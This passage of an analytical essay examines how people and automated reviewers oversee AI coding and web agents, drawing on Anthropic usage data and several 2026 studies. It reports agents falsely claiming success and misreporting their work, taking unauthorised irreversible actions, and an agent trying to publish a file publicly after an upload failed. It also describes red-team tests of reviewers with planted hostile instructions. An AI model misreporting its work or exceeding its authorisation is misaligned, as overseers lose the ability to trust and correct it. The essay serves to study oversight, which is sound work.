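This switch probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns. Suppose that experience changes only how often people turn off approval, and that sessions with and without approval contain equally many turns. For auto-approval's growth from 20% to 40% of sessions to produce the whole rise, people would have to interrupt roughly 21% of turns without approval and only 1% of turns with it, which is an implausibly wide gap. The other cause could be skill, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks, which need more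 human input.

Harder tasks would also mean that the interruption rate could rise while supervision got worse. Suppose that new users' work contains 80 mistakes worth stopping in every 1,000 turns, at most one per turn, and that they interrupt 50 times. If every interruption stopped a mistake, they would catch 63% of them. Experienced users with harder work might face 200 mistakes in the same number of turns and interrupt 90 times, which would catch at most 45%.

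Many interruptions don't stop a mistake. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same mix applied to experienced users, they would supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

Figures from Anthropic's own staff are another reason not to treat interruptions as a measure of good supervision. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic took more interruptions among customers as a sign of active monitoring, but fewer could also be consistent with good supervision, because how often someone should intervene depends on how many mistakes the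 agent makes.

Anthropic's usage records show when users stopped the AI but not which mistakes they missed, so nobody can use the records to calculate what share of mistakes users catch.

The experienced users were also unusual. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its results on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. An ordinary employee might never supervise an agent that intensively. Anthropic also notes that coding suits this kind of supervision because developers can test the result and compare it with the previous version before releasing it.

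Most turns were also short, with a median of about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. The agent often stopped by itself to ask a question. Few of these users therefore had to watch an uninterrupted run for half an hour, which Bainbridge considered the limit.

People also seem to be less involved when the work is more complex. Anthropic separately analyzed actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks take many steps, so approving each one is impractical. Both estimates are probably too high, because the model used to classify the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

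Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The weak results for approval prompts support this conclusion. But the usage data don't show that monitoring catches more errors than approval does, and Anthropic sells a product that is more useful when fewer actions need approval.

### Preventing problems and catching them

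Researchers can use an experiment to count the mistakes that usage data leave out. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents that operate websites. The study compared four oversight strategies that differed in how the person and agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved.

The strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered a problematic action than on whether they corrected it. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people did not show an equally strong improvement in stopping the ones that were visible. Interviews and comments suggested that a stop button was not enough, because people also had to recognise, while the agent was working, when their judgement was needed.

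That distinction affects how a company should measure supervision. Suppose an agent without a plan takes 20 problematic actions and the supervisor corrects 30% of them, or six, leaving 14 uncorrected. With a plan, the agent takes 10, and at the same rate the supervisor corrects three, leaving seven. The plan halves the number of uncorrected actions even though the supervisor is no better at monitoring. A manager who counted only corrections would see them fall from six to three and might conclude that supervision had got worse.

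This finding adds to the earlier experiment in which people trusted flawed plans. Even if a person misses the flaws in a plan, the plan may still keep the agent from causing problems. Chen and colleagues found that people rated no single strategy best on every measure, and that each strategy's effect on trust depended on the situation.

People who watch an agent closely can prevent harm without understanding what is wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate visitors into choices such as an unwanted purchase. Supervision made people less likely to fall for the dark patterns in 14 of 16 tasks. They often avoided the manipulation without identifying it, by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll to the end of a page.

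The same caution would suit the invoice clerk if pausing causes few problems, but it would also interrupt a lot of harmless work. Watching also led participants to concentrate on the agent's actions and made them more vulnerable to manipulation elsewhere on the page. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight people described switching between the two, often missing actions because the page changed so quickly.

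A clearer record of an agent's steps does not necessarily help people judge them more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of that record. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident in their decisions, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that evaluated the display by asking staff whether they liked it would probably overestimate how much it improved their decisions.

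### How developers supervise agents in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used coding agents for work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily. The paper describes four kinds of oversight work.

| Kind of work | When it happens | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
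| A priori control | Before giving the agent a task | Wrote standing instructions and listed things it must never delete | They knew little about how the agent worked |
| Co-planning | Before the agent starts | Drafted a plan with it and split the task into small pieces | They could not tell in advance how much detail it needed |
| Real-time monitoring | While the agent works | Glanced at its log or stated reasoning | Mid-task corrections were inefficient and unreliable |
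| Post hoc review | After the agent finishes | Read the changed code and ran tests | Code they had not written took longer to understand |

The division into before, during and after the agent's work partly reflects the interviews, since Dhanorkar and colleagues asked about each stage. How the developers distributed their effort is more informative. They discussed review after the fact the most and rarely monitored the agent while it was working. Most never set out to read its reasoning. One said that correcting a misdirected agent did not get it back on track, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

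Developers who did notice trouble during a run often relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or too many conversation turns. That fits Anthropic's finding that 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. This suggests that some apparent active monitoring is a reaction to obvious signs, which silent errors don't produce.

Skipping the monitoring may have been reasonable. These developers gave their agents small, quick tasks, so it was easier to wait and check the result. They also put their effort into prevention by splitting up the work and agreeing on a plan, and Chen and colleagues found that prevention had the more reliable benefit. The approach would be riskier for an agent that works for hours or takes actions nobody can undo.

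The developers also checked the agent's work more closely when the stakes were higher. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would need to know exactly what the code did to make decisions. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration.

When they reviewed finished work, many took one of four shortcuts:

- **Judging the plan instead of the work.** Developers assumed that the agent had done what its plan described. One looked at the plan and the outcome and did not care what happened in between. Yet another had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently.
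- **Treating passed tests as proof.** Test results are quicker to read than code. One developer argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code at all, but also said that people would have to take full responsibility for those tests.
- **Skimming.** Developers glanced over summaries, explanations and lists of changes. One checked whether the agent's work matched its stated reasoning, although another estimated that an agent is wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and sounds just as confident.
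- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt safer when they agreed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That seems fair, and each shortcut will catch some errors. But the evidence often comes from the agent itself, which may have written the plan, the summary and even the tests. If the agent misunderstands the task, all three can contain the same mistake. For example, if the invoice agent misses the need to compare account numbers, its plan and tests will leave out that check, and it will accurately report in its summary that everything it checked was fine.

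The interviews can't establish how common these habits are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as do Dhanorkar and colleagues, and most participants had generous budgets and good tools. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more trouble. An accounts clerk, for instance, usually has no tests to run on a payment, so her only shortcut may be to glance at the agent's summary.

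## How well people check an agent's finished work

An auditor reviewing a month of payments an agent has made has more time and evidence than a clerk who watches the agent make them. But the auditor did not see the decisions behind the payments, so she has to work out what the agent did before she can judge it.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on handing research over to AI agents, argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's logic. Similarly, judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. This is an argument rather than a measurement. It applies where the result depends on reasoning the reviewer can't see, but not to tasks like the auditor's comparison of two account numbers, which takes seconds and doesn't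 require knowing how the agent arrived at either.

Spreadsheets often hide an agent's reasoning. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* that an agent's decisions go straight into the cells, which display values and hide the formulas behind them. Suppose an agent finds some delivery dates missing, fills them in with the invoice date and then calculates late fees. Anyone watching that step could have objected to the assumption, but a reviewer who opens the finished sheet sees a column of plausible fees and may not notice it.

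The errors left in finished work also tend to be the hardest to find. For example, when a coding agent runs tests and repairs its code until they pass, the only errors left are silent ones that the tests can't detect.

Such errors can accumulate. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 rounds, even the best models had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content. The damage came in sparse, severe errors, so someone who read a few paragraphs after each round could easily find nothing wrong. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones probably make fewer such errors, but reviewers would then have less reason to look for them.

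### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people find silent errors. In the study, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. Before moving on, they had to pass automated checks whose contents they could not see. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

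Each participant received two correct programs, two with a silent defect that passed the checks, and two with a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. In one task, the program had to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, but the version with the silent defect ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

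Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the study recorded an outcome. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first half of the study, and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second), so a manager would learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

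The time participants took was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also rated their checking as more thorough when they had fixed a defect. These ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because people who generally called themselves thorough did not check more than others. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable signs of good checking.

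The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The silent defects were also far more common than in most offices, which may have made people more suspicious as the study went on. However, some participants said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more carefully if more depended on the result.

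### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each of the 71 cases.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
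| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In more than nine cases out of ten, people checked more than the study required, but much of the extra checking could not have revealed the defect. Some just asked the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. Participants missed the defect 43 times, and they had produced evidence of it in only nine of those cases. Telling these people to check more would probably have led to more of the same checks, because they first needed to think of what might be wrong.

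Programming skill helped people fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain. People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were not measurably better at finding the defects than people who rarely did.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. These samples are very small. The 9% comes from six people, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 40%. The difference persisted after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive, not conclusive. Overall, people fixed about four in ten silent defects whether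 the visible failure came before or after. If the effect is real, scrutiny can fade long before trust in the agent has recovered.

People improved more after learning how they had done. Participants saw the results for their first three programs halfway through the study. They had fixed 10 of 36 silent defects by then, and they fixed 18 of 35 in the second half. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised defects more often. One participant had expected to pass all three tasks, failed one, and then checked more thoroughly in case there was a trap. Perhaps people learn more from finding out that their own checking failed than from seeing the agent fail. But participants also had more practice by the second half, and the study can't separate the two explanations because everyone received the feedback. Average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 before the feedback to 4.09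 after.

### Checking something shorter

A reviewer who can't read all the code could instead check a short statement of what it should do. Programmers can write these statements as assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if the result breaks a rule. An assertion for the billing program might check that a charge and an equal refund leave a total of zero. If the assertion is right and the program satisfies it, the reviewer doesn't have to work out how the program handles refunds.

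However, a language model may also have written the assertion. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers whether such assertions were correct. The programmers accepted about 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, so they could distinguish the two only weakly. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both.

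Adding a plain-language explanation did not improve programmers' judgement overall. Explanations that misdescribed the assertion, for example by omitting or adding a requirement, raised programmers' average confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25, and made them less accurate than good explanations did. A short check written by the agent therefore saves reading, but someone still has to be able to recognise a bad check.

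### Better records of what the agent did

Another approach is to make the agent's record of its work easier to review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies at Microsoft Research that led to the display mentioned earlier. The display helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had experience with agents.

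The first study used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and keeps a log of its steps, with summaries and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once. In one, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the log listed three items as added to a shopping cart that held only two, and the participant believed the log. Many participants also found the log long and repetitive.

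The second study therefore tested three kinds of summary, and participants could still read the full log. They judged whether the agent's answers were correct.

| Summary | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text linked to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

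Each kind of summary came with its own questions, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the questions were. But participants' comments help explain why the flowchart did worst. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable process can still include a badly executed step. For example, a flowchart might show that the agent matched the invoice to the order, confirmed delivery and paid the supplier, which looks sensible even if the money went to a fraudster's account.

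For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the log, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73%) with the old display and 37 of 48 (77%) with the new one.

That small gain came from participants wrongly rejecting two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. The averages in the paper imply that they caught no more errors with the new display, missing 11 of 24 wrong answers with each. When they did find an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old.

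When people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display, up from 3.6 with the old one. With only 11 such cases for each display, the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. A plausible reason for the increase is that people may have taken the new display's green ticks for independent confirmation. The researchers had annotated the display by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick if the record listed it as met, even if the agent had not met it.

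In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), twenty people reviewed tasks that contained errors by the agent or in its instructions, and they found more of these errors with a diagram of the agent's finished work than without it. This comparison was less demanding than the one in which Microsoft's flowchart did poorly, because participants without the diagram had only the chat with the agent, whereas Microsoft's participants always had a detailed log. Wu and colleagues' participants also succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. A diagram may help if it leads people to the evidence, but mislead them if they judge the work from the diagram alone.

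### Taking part before the work is finished

Sabouri and colleagues argue that people should take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, and that improving the review of finished work is the wrong goal. They built Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel that stops after changing data or formulas or making a decision that affects later steps. It shows the formula it used and explains why. The user can then ask questions, correct that step or try an alternative without losing the original.

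Sixteen people, most of them graduate students, completed one financial task with Pista and another with a version of the same agent that made all its changes at once and summarised them afterwards. Their explanations of what the agent had done included an average of 4.4 relevant points with Pista and 2.9 with the other version. They also felt more in control with Pista, and 12 of the 16 felt more strongly that the result was their own work.

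The results were about equally good. Participants met 53% of the task's requirements with Pista and 50% with the other version. They detected an average of 2.1 problems per session with Pista and 1.8 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small study. Sabouri and colleagues describe individual errors that participants said they would otherwise have missed, but the study doesn't support their broader conclusion that effective oversight requires taking part.

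It also has something in common with the Microsoft display study. Participants trusted Pista more, and one felt less need to check thoroughly as a result, although nearly half the requirements remained unmet. Following each step appears to increase trust whether or not it improves the work. The better understanding is still useful in itself. An accountant who has to defend a spreadsheet to her manager needs to know how the agent calculated the figures, even if the total is right.

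The drawback is that working this way takes up the person's attention for the whole task.

### A company that doubled its output

Participants in these experiments each reviewed a few pieces of work, but in a company the amount to review grows with what the agents produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews before they become part of the product.

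In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers proposed an average of 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 a month by April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written, and the typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61. Other things also changed over this period, and He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI use raised each developer's output by 46%.

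Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of changes roughly tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of all changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
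| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

People commented on more changes in total than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. For every 1,000 changes at the start, about 390 received a written comment and 110 had no human review. With volume up 3.1 times, the equivalent figures would be about 650 and 990.

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for close reading and approved the rest. An approval without comment can still be careful, however, since a good change may not need one.

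Reviewers seem to have given AI-written changes at least as much attention as other changes. After the goal took effect, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than the same developers' other changes of similar size, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review, and late in the period it began to let software approve some of them.

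*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a milder version of this pattern in code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People consistently reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes. By June 2026, the number of human comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest.

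*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them and visible human participation in only 16%. Some people may have read the code without leaving a record, so the share checked by a person is probably higher than 16%.

Developers don't report this difference in their own habits. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones, yet they described largely the same kinds of checks for both. They may distrust AI-written changes and still not review them more closely, especially if they have twice as many changes to get through.

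### What reverted changes can show

The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly at the company that doubled its output. This is some evidence that quality held up, because developers would probably have reverted a larger share if more of the code had been broken.

But a defect leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change, so silent errors don't lead to reverts. Developers may also fix a faulty change instead of undoing it, so He and colleagues looked for bug fixes as well. Developers were more likely to propose a bug fix in the week after completing an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also more likely to propose a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, with no sign of extra repair work. This test is rough because the data did not show whether a fix concerned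 the same files as the earlier change.

The revert rate could stay the same while quality fell. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, of which 100 contain a defect. Developers notice half of these and revert a fifth of the ones they notice, which gives 10 reverts, or 1% of changes. A year later the company makes 2,000 changes, of which 300 contain a defect. Developers have less time to check, so they notice only a third. They again revert a fifth of those, which gives 20 reverts, still 1% of changes. Unnoticed defects have meanwhile risen from 50 to 200.

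Nothing in the study indicates that this happened. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out hidden defects, service failures or code that will be harder to maintain. To find out, the company would have to examine changes that nobody had complained about.

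## Checks made by software: agents that ask and models that review

When agents produce more work than people can read, software has to do some of the checking. The agent can stop and ask when it is unsure, or an automated reviewer can approve or block its actions.

### When the agent asks

In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic looked at why the agent stopped and why users interrupted it. Anthropic's model sorted 500,000 completed turns by reason.

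| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

In about 60% of stops, the agent needed something only the user could supply: a preference, a clearer request or a password. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and as tasks became more complex, its questions increased faster than users' interruptions did.

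Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The counts can't show whether it stops at the right moments, because they leave out the mistakes it made without asking.

A question is worth asking if, on average, it saves more time than it takes. Suppose the invoice agent finds a delivery date missing. Asking the clerk takes two minutes, and a wrong guess takes 40 minutes to repair. If she always answers correctly, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If she reads only half the questions properly and accepts the agent's guess on the rest, each question prevents half as many mistakes, so the threshold rises to 10%. An agent that asks about everything brings back approval fatigue, which makes its questions less useful, and the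 clerk may then miss one about a payment that can't be reversed.

The agent must also wait for an answer, or the stop doesn't protect the user. *Claude Code* (Alders, 2026) describes a version released on 1 July 2026 in which the agent carried on if nobody answered its question within 60 seconds. Silence counted as consent, as it does with the invoice agent that announces a payment and waits an hour for objections. Anthropic soon changed this, and according to the release notes (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*), questions no longer time out unless the user chooses that setting.

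The February figures may also overstate how often Claude Code asks today. Manual approval was the default then. According to Anthropic's current documentation, switching on the automated reviewer encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. A developer who switches it on to avoid permission prompts may therefore lose some useful questions too.

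An agent can ask only about what it recognises as uncertain. The invoice agent never compared the account numbers, so it paid the fraudster without asking.

### When the agent's own report is wrong

An agent can also be wrong about what it has already done. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions that developers had recorded and shared publicly. The study looked for breakdowns, defined as cases where the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A language model extracted the cases, and a second pass discarded nearly half of them for lack of evidence. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining cases by hand and found that 93% were genuine.

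That left 16,118 breakdowns. In 23% of them, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. For example, it might say that an upload had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. In over a quarter of these cases, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for instance by reporting that a condition the developer had set was met when it wasn't.

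Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of breakdowns per developer message fell, but the share of breakdowns that involved misreporting grew. Some of this growth may come from developers moving to command-line agents, where misreporting accounted for 27% of breakdowns, compared with 20% for agents built into a code editor. The share also rose within each type of agent, but those increases were not statistically significant.

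The study can't show how often agents misreport, because it includes only the misreports that developers noticed and complained about. It misses false claims that developers believed.

Among the 1,504 breakdowns with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3% and after the developer objected in 91%. The 3% figure probably understates how often agents correct themselves, because a mistake that the agent fixed before anyone complained did not count as a breakdown.

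In nine in ten breakdowns, the developer only wasted effort or lost trust. Eleven breakdowns caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those an agent did something the developer had not authorised, such as finalising a release without confirmation. Preventing those actions required a check beforehand, not an honest report afterwards, and the check could not depend on the agent's opinion of its own work.

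### The path of an action through a reviewer

One incident inside Anthropic shows how an automated reviewer works. Claude Code tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

Before any action runs, Claude Code applies the fixed rules the user or company has set, which can allow the action, forbid it or require a person's approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code then allows most actions that only read information or edit files in the project folder. The second model reviews nearly everything else, including attempts to publish a file. Very broad allow-rules, such as permission for every command that starts with `python`, don't apply in this mode because they would exempt the riskiest commands from review.

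The reviewer blocked the attempt to publish the report, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next. Users often don't learn of a block, because the agent is given the reason for it and looks for a safer way to finish the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval.

Codex works in much the same way, except that it sends an action for review only when the agent asks to go outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer denied seven of the other 720. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

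After a denial, Codex also tells the agent not to pursue the same result through a workaround. A user who disagrees can approve the denied action for one retry. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer then considers that approval but can still refuse if company policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

The two companies disagree about what the reviewer should see. In the design Anthropic first described, the reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages it had read. With the explanations, the reviewer might accept an agent's claim that a deletion was safe because the user had implicitly agreed to it. Leaving out what the agent had read also kept hostile instructions in a web page from reaching the reviewer. Anthropic tested a version that included both the explanations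 and the contents, and it did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

OpenAI's reviewer does see the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, though not its hidden reasoning. This context can help, because if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, a reviewer without the results can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. Neither company has published a comparison of the two designs on the same cases, so it is unclear which catches more problems.

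### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic's first results came from a two-stage reviewer. The first stage was a quick yes-or-no filter, biased towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the model checked that action again with step-by-step reasoning.

On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the filter alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5%, and adding the second stage reduced it to 0.4%. But the second stage also let more harmful actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%.

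Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. At these rates, the filter alone would catch about nine of them and block roughly 850 harmless actions. The full process would catch about eight and block about 40 harmless ones. Developers would probably switch off a tool that blocked 850 harmless actions, so missing one more harmful action to avoid about 800 false alarms seems reasonable. Five in six of the full process's blocks would still be mistakes, but the agent would usually only have to try again.

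In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the change's history on the shared server. The request is related to the overwriting but does not authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but no version it tried did more good than harm.

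Later tests produced higher catch rates, but on different cases.

| Reviewer | Test cases | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version | 52 real actions that overstepped instructions | 83% |
| Anthropic, first version | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 94% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 89% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Artificial cases of overreach | 90.3% |
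| OpenAI, April 2026 | Artificial cases of hidden hostile instructions | 99.3% |

The 83% and 89% figures come from very different tests, so the rise is not evidence of progress. Anthropic planted the 1,053 commands among its testers' permission prompts, and they were obviously dangerous. The 52 earlier cases came from agents that were trying to help, so the reviewer had to work out what the user had authorised, the task it was worst at. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they include only actions that a person noticed.

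With only 52 cases, the first version's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 91%, a range that includes 89%. Anthropic may well have improved the reviewer in between, but these two numbers don't show that.

Better evidence of improvement comes from a two-week test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the attacks to strengthen the reviewer, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that, on the new attacks, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses, so neither rate estimates how often the reviewer would miss attacks in everyday work.

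OpenAI's 90.3% figure has similar limits. Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own work. The cases covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations, and the rate depends on how obvious those dangers were.

Another comparison is better evidence about the agents than about the reviewers. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions in material the agent reads could lead it to harm the user. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer on, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with OpenAI's reviewer on. But Anthropic reports that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against its latest models with no reviewer at all. Its reviewer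 had almost nothing to catch, so the result is weak evidence of how good the reviewer is. The test also left out the protections in both companies' own browser tools.

### Harm in real sessions

Test cases can't establish whether reviewers reduce harm in everyday use. Anthropic's only published evidence on this is a comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

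To get these figures, Anthropic had a model grade each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, where 0 meant easily undone, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A session counted towards the two percentages if it contained unrequested harm of severity 7 or more. Anthropic says manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity it tested.

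The main weakness is that users chose their own mode, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work. The opposite bias is also possible, if people who hand over approval tend to give their agents riskier tasks.

The grading could favour the automated reviewer too. The first version's most common mistake was to infer consent that the user had not given. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will record some of the harm the reviewer let through as requested by the user and leave it out of the 2.4%. People could measure how often this happens by checking a sample of the sessions.

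The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions it flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 200 manual ones and 600 automated ones. Rates of 6.3% and 2.4% would then mean about 13 harmful manual sessions and 14 harmful automated ones, so the automated mode's apparent advantage would disappear. Nothing suggests that the flags were this uneven, but the comparison is a fair guide to overall harm only if the systems flagged a similar share of sessions in each mode.

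Still, the result agrees with that of the experiment with planted commands, in which people could not choose their mode. Together, the two results make it likely that automated review stops more harm than the approval most developers actually give. Neither study compares automated review with careful human review.

### From option to default

Anthropic introduced automated review on 24 March 2026 as a preview for Team plan customers and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). Large companies on the Enterprise plan, and customers who use Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon, still had to switch it on themselves.

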